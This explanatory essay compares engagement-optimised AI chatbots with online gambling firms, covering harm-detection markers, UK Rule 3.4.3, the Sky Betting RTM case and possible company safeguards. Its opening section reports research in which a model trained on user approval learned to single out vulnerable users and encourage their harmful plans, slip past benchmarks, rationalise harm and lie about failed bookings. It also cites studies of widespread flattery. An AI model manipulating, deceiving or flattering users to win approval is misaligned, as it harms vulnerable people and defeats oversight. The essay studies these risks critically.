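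In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce such a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to simulate its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

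In one setting, the user confided in a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or theft. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval through harmful behaviour, in this case by encouraging the temptation. The other users rewarded sound advice. Each user's background text included a hint about their character, such as that they relied too much on the therapist or could make their own decisions.

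Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so because this earned the most approval, whereas treating all users the same way would have lost good ratings from one group or the other. The effect also appeared when the background text did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could learn to use other differences between the groups.

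A model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because those benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which could give a company false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a setting where the chatbot's attempts to book travel failed, the chatbot stopped lying about the bookings and began talking users out of making them.

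These experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to single out a small group, but they don't show that any company's chatbot has learned to do so. Williams and colleagues simulated the users, partly for ethical reasons, and designed the gameable ones to reward harmful replies. Real people are less consistent, and their vulnerability may be harder to infer from what they write. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would give similar feedback. They also saw harmful behaviour emerge in a second family of models, including a model about three times as large.

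### Later work with real users

Meta has since trained a model on real users' reactions, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers chose the heart partly because it correlates with retention. Among new users, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies they gave a heart on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in their second week.

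The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with others for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Much of the signal therefore came from a small, emotional part of the product's use.

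With this gain, the model's helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Han and colleagues preferred a smaller weight on hearts, which lowered the helpfulness score by 4% and raised hearts by about 10%.

Training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye rather than keep users talking, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the most heavily tuned version sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who wasn't leaving. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on hearts and training on conversation length can push a chatbot in opposite directions, even though both measures correlate with retention.

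Han and colleagues did not report whether the tuned versions brought people back more often, or whether lonely or distressed users responded differently. The targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in simulation therefore remains untested in a real product. Han and colleagues suggest training on retention itself in future, but note that it is harder to predict from individual replies.

Other studies suggest that flattery is widespread and that training models to be warm makes it worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Users also trusted sycophantic models more, so developers have little commercial reason to reduce the flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*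 (2025) found that this training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on plain questions and by 11 when the user stated a belief about the answer.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed chatbots' flattery, felt manipulated and stopped using chatbots for anything but practical tasks. A company might notice their withdrawal and realise something is wrong, but it also loses their ratings of replies in personal conversations, so more of that feedback comes from users who like being flattered.

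## How gambling firms came to use the same data for marketing and for protection

Online gambling companies faced the overlap between valuable customers and customers at risk long before AI companies did. They record every bet, deposit and withdrawal, and they earn most of their revenue from a small share of accounts. In Britain, the regulator also requires them to search those records for signs of harm. Marketing staff therefore use the data to find customers they can encourage to gamble more, while safety staff use the same data to find customers who may need to gamble less.

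### Who the money comes from

Seven operators gave researchers the records of 139,152 British accounts for the year to June 2019. The 10% of accounts with the largest total stakes produced 79% of the operators' revenue, according to the University of Liverpool. On average, an account in that top tenth brought in about 34 times as much as one outside it.

Account records don't show who has a gambling problem, so in 2021 the researchers surveyed 1,806 of the account holders. Those who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to have gambling problems two years later. Among the people with the largest losses who had since cut down, 19% said it was difficult, compared with 2% of those who had made a profit.

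The share of the money that comes from people with gambling problems is harder to establish. *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the regulator has asked companies for the figure, but their answers are confidential. The paper cites an estimate by Landman Economics that people with gambling problems generate 20% of online gambling profits, and people at moderate risk another 17%.

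Wardle and colleagues made their own estimate from a survey of people who bet on sport at least once a month. The survey included the nine-question Problem Gambling Severity Index, which asks, for example, whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. Scores run from 0 to 27, with three to seven indicating moderate risk and eight or more indicating problem gambling. The table combines these two groups as "at risk". It covers 3,865 people surveyed just before the pandemic and 2,980 of them surveyed again in the autumn of 2020.

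| Activity | At-risk share of players, before the pandemic | Their share of spending | At-risk share of players, autumn 2020 | Their share of spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All gambling | 13.1% | 28.5% | 14.1% | 43.5% |
| Online sports betting | 14.6% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 40.0% |
| Online casino | 34.7% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 89.8% |
| Lotteries | 12.5% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 15.0% |

The sports betting figures changed enormously in a few months, although the share of players at risk barely moved. A few very heavy spenders can have this effect. One person reported spending at least £100,000 on online casinos, which must be more than two-fifths of the first survey's casino spending. The second survey's casino total was only about £71,000, so it can't include that answer, and the at-risk group still accounted for 90% of the spending. The casino result therefore doesn't depend on one person, though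 it is based on only 98 at-risk players.

"Spending" here is probably closer to the amount people staked than to the amount they lost, so the 43.5% is not a share of revenue. Someone who wins £50 and bets it again adds to the total staked, but the company earns money only when customers lose.

Heavy spending and harm overlap, but neither reliably indicates the other. In autumn 2020, more than half of the spending came from people who were not at risk. Half of the at-risk group spent less than £227.50 in three months, or about £17.50 a week. A wealthy customer may lose £1,000 a week without trouble, while losing £50 may leave another unable to pay the rent. A company that flagged only its biggest spenders would annoy many customers who could afford their losses and miss many who were gambling money they needed.

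### The search for markers

GambleAware, a charity funded by donations from the gambling industry, commissioned PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017) to find out whether companies could make better use of the data they already held. Bet365, Ladbrokes, Sky Betting & Gaming and William Hill emailed a questionnaire to more than 160,000 active customers. PwC received replies from 10,635 of them (6.5%), of whom 675 scored as problem gamblers. It matched all the respondents' answers to up to two years of their betting and account records, without telling the companies anyone's score.

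PwC turned the records into more than 200 measures and ended up with 22 markers. Eight are facts about the customer, such as age, sex and marital status. The other 14 describe behaviour, including how often a customer deposits money, whether a deposit has failed, how much the gaps between betting days vary, and what share of sports bets the customer places between midnight and 4 a.m.

Given one problem gambler and one person with a score of zero, a model using only facts about the customer would rank the problem gambler as riskier 75% of the time. Adding ten behavioural markers raised this to 90.5%. The model that Sehgal and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations reached only 59% for depression. But PwC's task was easier because it excluded everyone who scored between one and seven, who made up 57% of the sample and included the people who are hardest to classify.

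A week of betting data improved the predictions considerably, and more than three to six months of data added little. For many customers, however, that week came from the middle of their history, so a company can't assume that a new customer's first week would be as informative.

To set thresholds for action, PwC focused on four types of customer who bet heavily or erratically. These customers made up 40% of the sample but included 78% of the problem gamblers. The table shows how three thresholds performed among them, a third of whom were problem gamblers. It also shows a later test on customers one company had excluded after its own investigations.

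| Threshold for a flag | Problem gamblers found | Flags that were right | Excluded customers found in the later test | Flags that were right in the later test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 81% | 62% | 81% | 45% |
| Middle | 62% | 71% | 69% | 49% |
| High | 16% | 85% | 31% | 62% |

Among 1,000 of these customers, 335 would be problem gamblers. The low threshold would find 272 of them and wrongly flag about 165 other people. The high threshold would find just 55 and wrongly flag only about ten. The better threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. PwC set the middle threshold by treating the two errors as equally bad, and the high one by treating a false alarm as three times as bad.

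The low threshold identified 81% of the problem gamblers in the four groups, but 22% of all the problem gamblers in the sample were outside those groups, so it identified only about 63% of the total.

The later test is a better guide to everyday use, but it had only 36 excluded customers. Some of the customers counted as wrongly flagged may have been problem gamblers whom the company had missed. On the other hand, PwC calculated the results as if 14.6% of customers were problem gamblers. At the 6.3% found in its own survey, only about one in four flags at the low threshold would be right, for the same base-rate reason that makes crises hard to detect.

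PwC suggested that a company match its response to how confident it is in a flag. It could put customers with lower risk scores on a watch list, contact those with higher scores, and limit betting only for those with the highest. Wrongly putting a customer on a watch list does little harm, so the company can tolerate more false alarms there than if every flag froze an account.

PwC also looked for sudden changes, which a risk score built over months may miss. It identified 39 patterns of change from one betting day to the next typical of problem gamblers. In one, a customer placed more than 800 bets in a day and then at least 50% more on the next betting day. Among the most erratic, high-spending customers, such patterns picked out 36% of the problem gamblers while flagging only 1.1% of betting days. However, PwC had selected the patterns because most of the people who showed them were problem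 gamblers, so the patterns would probably work less well on new customers.

A company also sees only the bets that people place with it. About 75% of problem gamblers used more than one gambling site, compared with about half of people who scored zero. Someone who loses £20 a day at each of five companies may look like a moderate customer to each of them. PwC recommended studying whether companies could detect problems jointly, which would mean sharing customers' data.

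Most later studies have not tested their markers against an independent measure of gambling problems. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 58 publications and found that only six, including PwC's, had used such a measure. In a newer example, Auer and Griffiths (2022) compared the survey scores of 1,287 customers with how intensely they gambled within a session.

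Other studies used substitutes for a diagnosis, such as whether customers closed their accounts or asked the company to exclude them. Companies already have this information, but it can be a poor guide to who has a gambling problem. In PwC's survey, 80% of problem gamblers had never excluded themselves, and only 31% of people who had were problem gamblers. A model that accurately predicts self-exclusion may therefore be finding customers who already recognise a need to stop, including many whose problems are mild.

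Delfabbro and colleagues conclude that some markers reliably distinguish levels of risk. One of the three reviewers worked for a gambling company, Kindred Group, but they openly acknowledge the shortage of independent tests. Researchers have put much more work into identifying risky gamblers than risky games. Of the 58 publications in the review, 45 were mainly about individual customers and only one was mainly about the products they used.

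### What British firms must do with the data

Britain now requires online gambling companies to look for signs of harm. The Gambling Commission's Rule 3.4.3, *Remote customer interaction*, is a condition of most online gambling licences, and most of it took effect in September 2022. A company that breaks the rule could face a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence.

Gambling companies must monitor customers from the moment they open an account. They must consider how much customers spend, how their spending changes, how long they gamble, and other signs in their gambling and account activity. They must also consider what customers tell them and whether customers use tools such as deposit limits. A marketing department would want much of the same information.

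The action the rule requires depends on the number and strength of the warning signs. When the signs are weaker, a company must take steps to prevent future harm and do more if those steps fail. Where appropriate, it must take strong action immediately instead of escalating gradually. If necessary, it must close the account.

Since February 2023, companies have also had to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm, and to prevent them from taking up new bonuses. The two uses of the data conflict most over these customers. Their heavy betting may still raise their expected value to the company, but the company can no longer send them offers.

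Companies must automate their response to strong indicators, so that customers don't have to wait for someone to read a report. Staff must then review how the automated process worked in each case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision. These checks protect people from false positives, although a company with many weak flags would need many reviewers.

Under the rule, each company defines "strong indicators" for itself, so a company that sets a very high threshold will have few customers to exclude from marketing. To limit this, the Gambling Commission makes companies compare the number of customers they contact with the published rate of problem gambling for the activity. If 5% of people who play a game have gambling problems, a company with 100,000 players should contact at least about 5,000 of them. But a company could contact that many customers and still miss the ones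 who have gambling problems.

Companies must also measure whether their interventions work and be able to show the regulator the results. Delfabbro and colleagues found evidence that limits, messages and feedback about a customer's gambling can help in the short term, but call for more research on long-term effects. An earlier literature review, summarised by PwC, found that some restrictions reduced risky gamblers' losses, but that it was unclear whether the reductions lasted or led to less harm.

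When customers gamble on several sites, a company can't easily tell whether its protective measures work. If it limits a customer's deposits and the customer moves to a competitor, the company's records will show a fall in gambling. To tell whether the customer gambled less overall, a researcher would need records from other companies or from the customer's bank.

### The customer whom Sky Betting valued but didn't flag

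A case against Sky Betting & Gaming shows how a threshold can fail. It concerns events between 2017 and 2019, before rule 3.4.3 took effect. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, was a problem gambler at the time. According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he activated his account in April 2017, and the company began sending him direct marketing that July. In August, PwC published its study, for which Sky Betting had supplied data. RTM lost £45,000, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026).

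Sky Betting kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer it tracked, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Some of its models were purely commercial. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes one that flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them. A safety team might have used the same flag as a reason to call the customer.

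The company's models classed RTM as a high-value customer. The company also had a system for stopping marketing to people at high risk, but it never flagged him. The High Court found that the system's financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. According to Computer Weekly, the company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

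RTM's case against Sky Betting was largely about consent. The company's records showed that when it updated its terms in 2018, he ticked boxes to accept them and kept his marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the privacy policy and would have ticked the boxes just to get past them. In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favour, holding that his gambling problem had impaired his choices so much that he had not freely consented to the use of his data or to the marketing.

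The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026. It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer clearly signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to the test. The judges reasoned that otherwise a company could never be sure that anyone had consented, and that the same uncertainty would affect other businesses, such as sellers of alcohol.

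Sky Betting and Britain's data protection regulator had both suggested, as a compromise, that a customer's vulnerability should matter if the company knew or should have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this test for consent too. But Lord Justice Warby, who gave the main judgment, suggested that such knowledge might make the company's use of the data unfair, which is a separate breach of data protection law.

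The court set aside the High Court's ruling on liability and sent the case back, with RTM's claims of unfairness still to be decided. SBC News described this as essentially a finding that Sky Betting could not have known that RTM's gambling problem might have affected his consent, but the court made no such finding. Sky Betting accepted that a gambling company can't rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler.

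According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care, but they must intervene if they know, or should know, of problem gambling. A duty that depends on what a company knows may give it a reason not to look for signs of a problem. Rule 3.4.3 reduces that incentive by requiring companies to monitor how much money and time customers spend, which would make it harder for a company to argue that it had no way of knowing.

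The Court of Appeal also found that Sky Betting had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, although much of the original case concerned cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Even if RTM had refused every cookie, the company would still have known what he bet, when he bet and how much he lost.

### Where the comparison fails

When a gambler loses £100, the company's revenue rises by £100. The customer may be able to afford the loss, but enough such losses are harmful in themselves. An hour with a chatbot involves no fixed loss of this kind, and Dana's log doesn't show whether the time was well spent. An AI company therefore needs more evidence than a gambling company before it can treat heavy use as a sign of harm.

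The link between harm and revenue is also weaker for a chatbot with a flat subscription. Heavy users pay no more than light ones, so a few troubled subscribers can't supply most of the income the way a few gamblers can. Companion apps that earn money from virtual currency or ads are more like gambling, because their most frequent users can bring in far more than the rest.

Gambling problems are also easier to find in usage data, partly because money appears in both the records and the questionnaire. People who have bet more than they can afford are likely to have large losses and failed deposits. Chatbot logs contain nothing equivalent, and night-time use was only a weak marker of depression. AI companies shouldn't expect to match PwC's 90.5% just by collecting 200 measures of their own.

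Chatbot companies instead have a record of what people say, already in a form that software can read. Betting records can show that someone lost £500 at three in the morning, but not that they had just separated from their partner. Gambling companies come closest to this kind of information when a customer contacts them, and PwC gives the extreme example of someone who phones after a big loss and says they are suicidal. PwC thought such contacts would be a useful marker, but the gambling companies didn't hold them in a form it could analyse.

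RTM argued that his betting records revealed an addiction and so deserved the extra protection that the law gives to sensitive data. Sky Betting would have had to infer the addiction from his bets, whereas a chatbot user may type out a diagnosis, a fear of being alone and the time of night when it is worst. Such details make some crises easier to detect, but they also make the data more dangerous in the hands of a marketing team. A chatbot can even use them in its next reply, which a ban on marketing emails and bonuses would not prevent.

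## What a company can do when the signals coincide

An AI company can change how it runs its business or how it treats individual users. Changes to the business, such as a new measure of success, affect every user a little and don't require the company to decide who is vulnerable. Changes aimed at one user can help that person more, but they rely on signals that are often wrong.

### Changing the measure of success

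The least intrusive step is to stop treating time spent as a goal. OpenAI has said since August 2025 that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent, though it tracks whether people return. It argues that its interests match its users' because people will keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them. This argument is plausible for hours of use, since longer sessions raise computing costs but not a flat fee. It is less convincing for return visits, because they help predict renewals whether Dana comes back out of satisfaction or need.

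The cost of this step depends on how the company earns its money. If Dana logged off at eleven instead of one, a subscription-funded company would save two hours of computing, while an ad-funded company would lose two hours of advertising. Outsiders also have no regular way to check which targets a company sets its staff. Two months after OpenAI played down the importance of time spent, its "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily users, and the public knows this only because journalists reported it.

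A company can also limit how much any one person's sessions count toward the total. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, a flattering update raised total sessions by 3.9% because 50 vulnerable users opened 25% more of them. If the company counted no more than two sessions per person per day, the total would fall from 1,050 to about 1,003, and the update would fail the test. The cap requires no judgement about anyone's mental health, but it would hide healthy heavy use, such as programmers opening a chatbot 20 times a day for work.

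A cap removes a reward for harm but doesn't measure the harm. To measure it, a company needs guardrail metrics, which must not worsen however much a change helps growth. They might include the share of users who say they lose sleep because of the chatbot, or how often the model flatters people in tests. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released its sycophantic update in April 2025.

An average across all users would hide harm to a small group, so the company should report results for the heaviest users separately. It has to select them by how much they used the product before the test. Otherwise, a version that turns more people into heavy users would change who is in the group, and the company would be comparing different kinds of people.

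A guardrail can miss real harm if the sample is too small. Suppose a company surveys 500 heavy users of each version, and 10% report lost sleep with the old version and 12% with the new one. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about six. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a company that blocks only significant harm would release the update. A safer rule is to set a limit in advance, such as two points, and release the update only if the whole range lies below it. Detecting a two-point rise reliably takes about 3,800 answers per version. If only 2% of people respond, as in Ernala and colleagues' Facebook survey, the company would have to send 190,000 invitations per version. A small companion app, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't have enough users for this.

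*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) recommends that regulators require companies to exclude emotional-support conversations from their engagement metrics. A company could do this voluntarily by labelling these conversations automatically and dropping them before it compares versions. Classifiers often mislabel individual conversations, but that matters less when nobody acts on a single label. The company could lose a considerable amount of signal, because conversations like these supplied much of it when Meta trained a model on heart emojis. It would still need to include them in its guardrail metrics, or it would miss the harm too.

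### Keeping warning signs away from sales

British gambling companies must stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, and an AI company could adopt the same rule. If its safety software flagged Dana, the company would add Dana to a list of people who get no discounts, upgrade offers or messages asking them to come back. Growth staff would see that they couldn't market to Dana, but not why. The list should also include everyone who has opted out of marketing, so that a name on it reveals nothing about the person's health.

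Withholding offers from people on the list costs little if the list is short. Suppose 2% of subscribers are on it, each pays $10 a month, and going without the offers cuts their monthly retention from 90% to 89%. Expected lifetime revenue falls by about $9 for each person on the list, which averages to about 18 cents across all subscribers.

The rule fails if the threshold is too high, as it was at Sky Betting, whose system never flagged a customer the company valued highly. It can also fail when software chooses whom to target, because a model trained to predict who will buy an upgrade may pick out lonely people from their late-night use, even without access to safety flags. The company therefore has to remove listed users after the model makes its selection. An AI companion can also make a sales pitch during a conversation, so the rule has to cover its replies too.

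### Making the chatbot less eager for a bond

A month-long randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues supports making chatbots less relationship-seeking. Warmer versions made people more attached but brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a company could reduce warmth from that level with little risk of depriving the average user of a lasting benefit. Users would probably still confide in a cooler chatbot, because people were comfortable sharing personal information with every version (68 on a 100-point scale, on average), although warmth increased their comfort further.

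Some behaviours, such as manipulative replies to a goodbye, are worth removing whatever the right level of warmth is. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that express needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. A company can look for such replies by having a language model play a user who says goodbye or mentions a friend, then counting how often the companion discourages the user from leaving or seeing other people.

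The main drawback is slower growth, but a short test would make this look worse than it is, because the warm versions had lost most of their lead in engagement by the end of the trial.

People who have a bond with a chatbot may feel rejected if it becomes more distant. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. A company can avoid some of this by giving the more distant version to new users first, and by changing it gradually for existing users and explaining the change.

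### Break reminders, limits and age checks

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. During a long session, users see a pop-up suggesting a break and can dismiss it by pressing "Keep chatting". The announcement included no figures on whether the reminders change users' behaviour.

These reminders depend on session length, but *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that frequency of use and changes in use may be better signs of dependence. Dana might see a reminder every night and soon stop reading it, while someone who opened 40 short conversations a day might never see one. A monthly summary of hours, times of day and changes from the previous month would be useful to both.

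There is better evidence for limits that people set for themselves, which reduced social media use in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But those limits were hard to override, and the researchers walked people through setting them. A company that hides a weaker tool in its settings can say it offers help even though almost nobody uses the tool. An ad-funded company has a financial reason to do this, because it loses money when a limit works.

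Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do less good. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports on an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague. They argue that such reminders are unlikely to protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Their argument is consistent with the case of the user who grieved for a companion despite knowing that it wasn't human, though the paper is not a trial.

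Character.AI has gone furthest in restricting access. It faced legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. OpenAI uses software in most markets to predict which users are under 18. Age is easier to define than vulnerability, but an age limit does not help an adult like Dana. The software will also misjudge some users' ages, and a teenager who loses one companion may find another on an app without checks.

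### Responding to someone in danger

A chatbot can respond to signs of danger by changing its replies, suggesting a helpline or bringing in another person. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A more careful model may give a safer answer, but the tone changes when the user is most upset. Some users complained that the switch interrupted conversations with a model they had chosen for emotional support.

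OpenAI's own tests show large improvements in ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer, though they found it poor at detecting harmful patterns over long conversations. Outsiders still depend on the company for estimates of how many people are affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, repeats OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of heightened attachment.

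Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a Trusted Contact, who must accept the role within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the team agrees that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through.

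Reviewing cases that quickly could become difficult if many people enrol. At OpenAI's October 2025 rates, about 1.8 million users a week would now show possible signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them had enrolled, the team would have 18,000 cases a week, or 107 an hour around the clock, not counting false alarms.

The people who most need this feature may also be the least likely to use it. An isolated user may have nobody to name. Others have people they could name but don't want them to know. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. An October 2026 report found that a similar feature, ChatGPT's alerts to parents about their teenagers, had failed.

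Companies also need staff who can recognise a report of harm. Adler recounts that Allan Brooks kept getting generic answers from OpenAI's support staff even after he asked them to pass his case to the safety or legal team. Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams to handle users in crisis and test whether chatbots describe their own abilities honestly. Trained staff are expensive at ChatGPT's scale, but when a user writes in about psychological harm, the company avoids most of the uncertainty that makes other signals hard to use.

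### The risks of taking a companion away

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere, without warning. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

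*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Negative posts also rose far more than they had at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update. People in distress may have been more likely to post, so the figures don't measure what share of users suffered. Mentions of refunds rose even more sharply, from 3 to 321, so the change carried a commercial risk too. In March, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

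OpenAI has removed GPT-4o twice. In August 2025, it withdrew the model without notice when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that very few people still used GPT-4o and that newer models offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth. Some business customers kept access until April (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model on their own computers.

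Two weeks' notice of the February retirement did not prevent a backlash. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that activity peaked around that retirement, not around the abrupt removal in August. The notice may have given people time to organise as well as prepare. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so they reflect a committed group.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 disruptions to AI companions, half of which companies had made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30, they ran classifiers on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. After the changes, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. If 1% of posts would otherwise have expressed suicidal thoughts, about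 1.1% would do so after a change. The margin of error for suicidal expression runs from a slight fall in the odds to a 25% rise.

Changes that removed something the relationship relied on, such as a model or a kind of conversation, raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with other changes. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 disruptions. These comparisons rest on 19 events, and Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had already provoked complaints. Their classifiers might also mislabel a post about a companion's "death" as suicidal.

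Letting users return to the old version after an update seems to ease their sense of loss, though not completely. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an update. Those whose companion turned cold rated their expected mourning at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could return to the old version. The average was 8 for people whose companion stayed the same, with no mention of going back. In Harvard's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas suggests that companies try updates first on less invested users, such as those on free plans. That limits the damage from a bad update, but a calm reaction from casual users is weak evidence of how subscribers who are attached to their companions will respond.

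People grieve even when a harmful relationship ends, so users' grief after a change doesn't prove that the company should have left the product alone. Neither Reddit study followed people long enough to show whether they were eventually better off. The evidence supports making the narrowest change that deals with the danger, removing features slowly, explaining the change, and letting users keep old conversations. In Replika's case, better age checks might have been enough.

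### Objections

Many users object that adults should be free to choose their attachments. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts about GPT-4o's first removal and found that the loss of choice was a major theme. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This is a good argument against forced limits and abrupt removals, but a weak one for replies that make it harder to leave, or for a default personality that a company chose because it brought people back. A company can respect choice by letting adults openly select a warm style.

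A person can also choose a product and depend on it at the same time. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant said their biggest concern was emotional dependence on ChatGPT, then called GPT-5 horrible because it had no warmth. A company could address the complaint by restoring the old model, or the worry by withholding it, but asking the person what they want to change would take both seriously.

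Privacy is a more serious problem for measures aimed at individuals. A company that infers depression from someone's logs creates sensitive information that the person never agreed to share. Guardrails avoid most of this problem because the company needs only group results from volunteers. For individuals, the company can ask a question instead of inferring the answer, delete the response after a set period, and bar its use in advertising. Crisis detection does require software to read messages, and people who know this may stop confiding. If someone like Rottenberg, who told nobody else, stopped confiding, the only sign of danger could be lost.

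False positives can insult people or leave them feeling abandoned. A novelist whose chatbot keeps offering helpline numbers will be annoyed. A grieving person may feel punished for speaking honestly if the chatbot suddenly turns formal. Companies can reduce the harm by reserving disruptive steps for strong evidence and making sure safer replies are still kind.

Some people also benefit from companions. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, suggests that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. The trials also found that people felt relief after conversations, although little of it lasted. A company that takes these benefits seriously has to count a restriction as a failure if users are lonelier afterwards, even if their hours of use fall.

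Companies reply that if they act alone, they will lose customers to less careful rivals. OpenAI's experience after GPT-5 suggests that this fear is realistic, and a user who moves to a worse app is no safer. But the risk depends on what the company changes. Most of the emotional replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to quit, so a company might gain by dropping them. Hinting that the user would miss something did not have this effect, so it is harder to give up voluntarily. Rules that bind every company would remove the disadvantage of acting alone.

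### Dana's renewal

Dana has spent three hours a night with the chatbot for months, and the subscription is due to renew in a week. The company's response should depend on how much evidence of harm it has.

Let *p* be the chance that Dana has a problem that a step would help with, *B* the good the step does if so, and *C* the harm it does if not. The step is worth taking if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

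*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the company has only the log, its evidence is weak. If 20% of users were dependent, a signal no better than night-time use would put the chance that Dana is one of them at about one in three. Suppose a renewal notice that shows Dana's 90 hours a month, with equally prominent buttons to renew, pause or cancel, does four units of good if Dana is dependent and one unit of harm if not. The notice does more good than harm on average if the chance of dependence is above 20%, so the company should send it. A forced limit of one hour a night might do ten units of good if it helps and ten of harm if it doesn't, so the chance that it helps would have to be above 50%. It helps only if Dana is dependent and the chatbot is causing the problem. If the chatbot is the cause for half of dependent users, that chance is about one in six, far too low to justify the limit.

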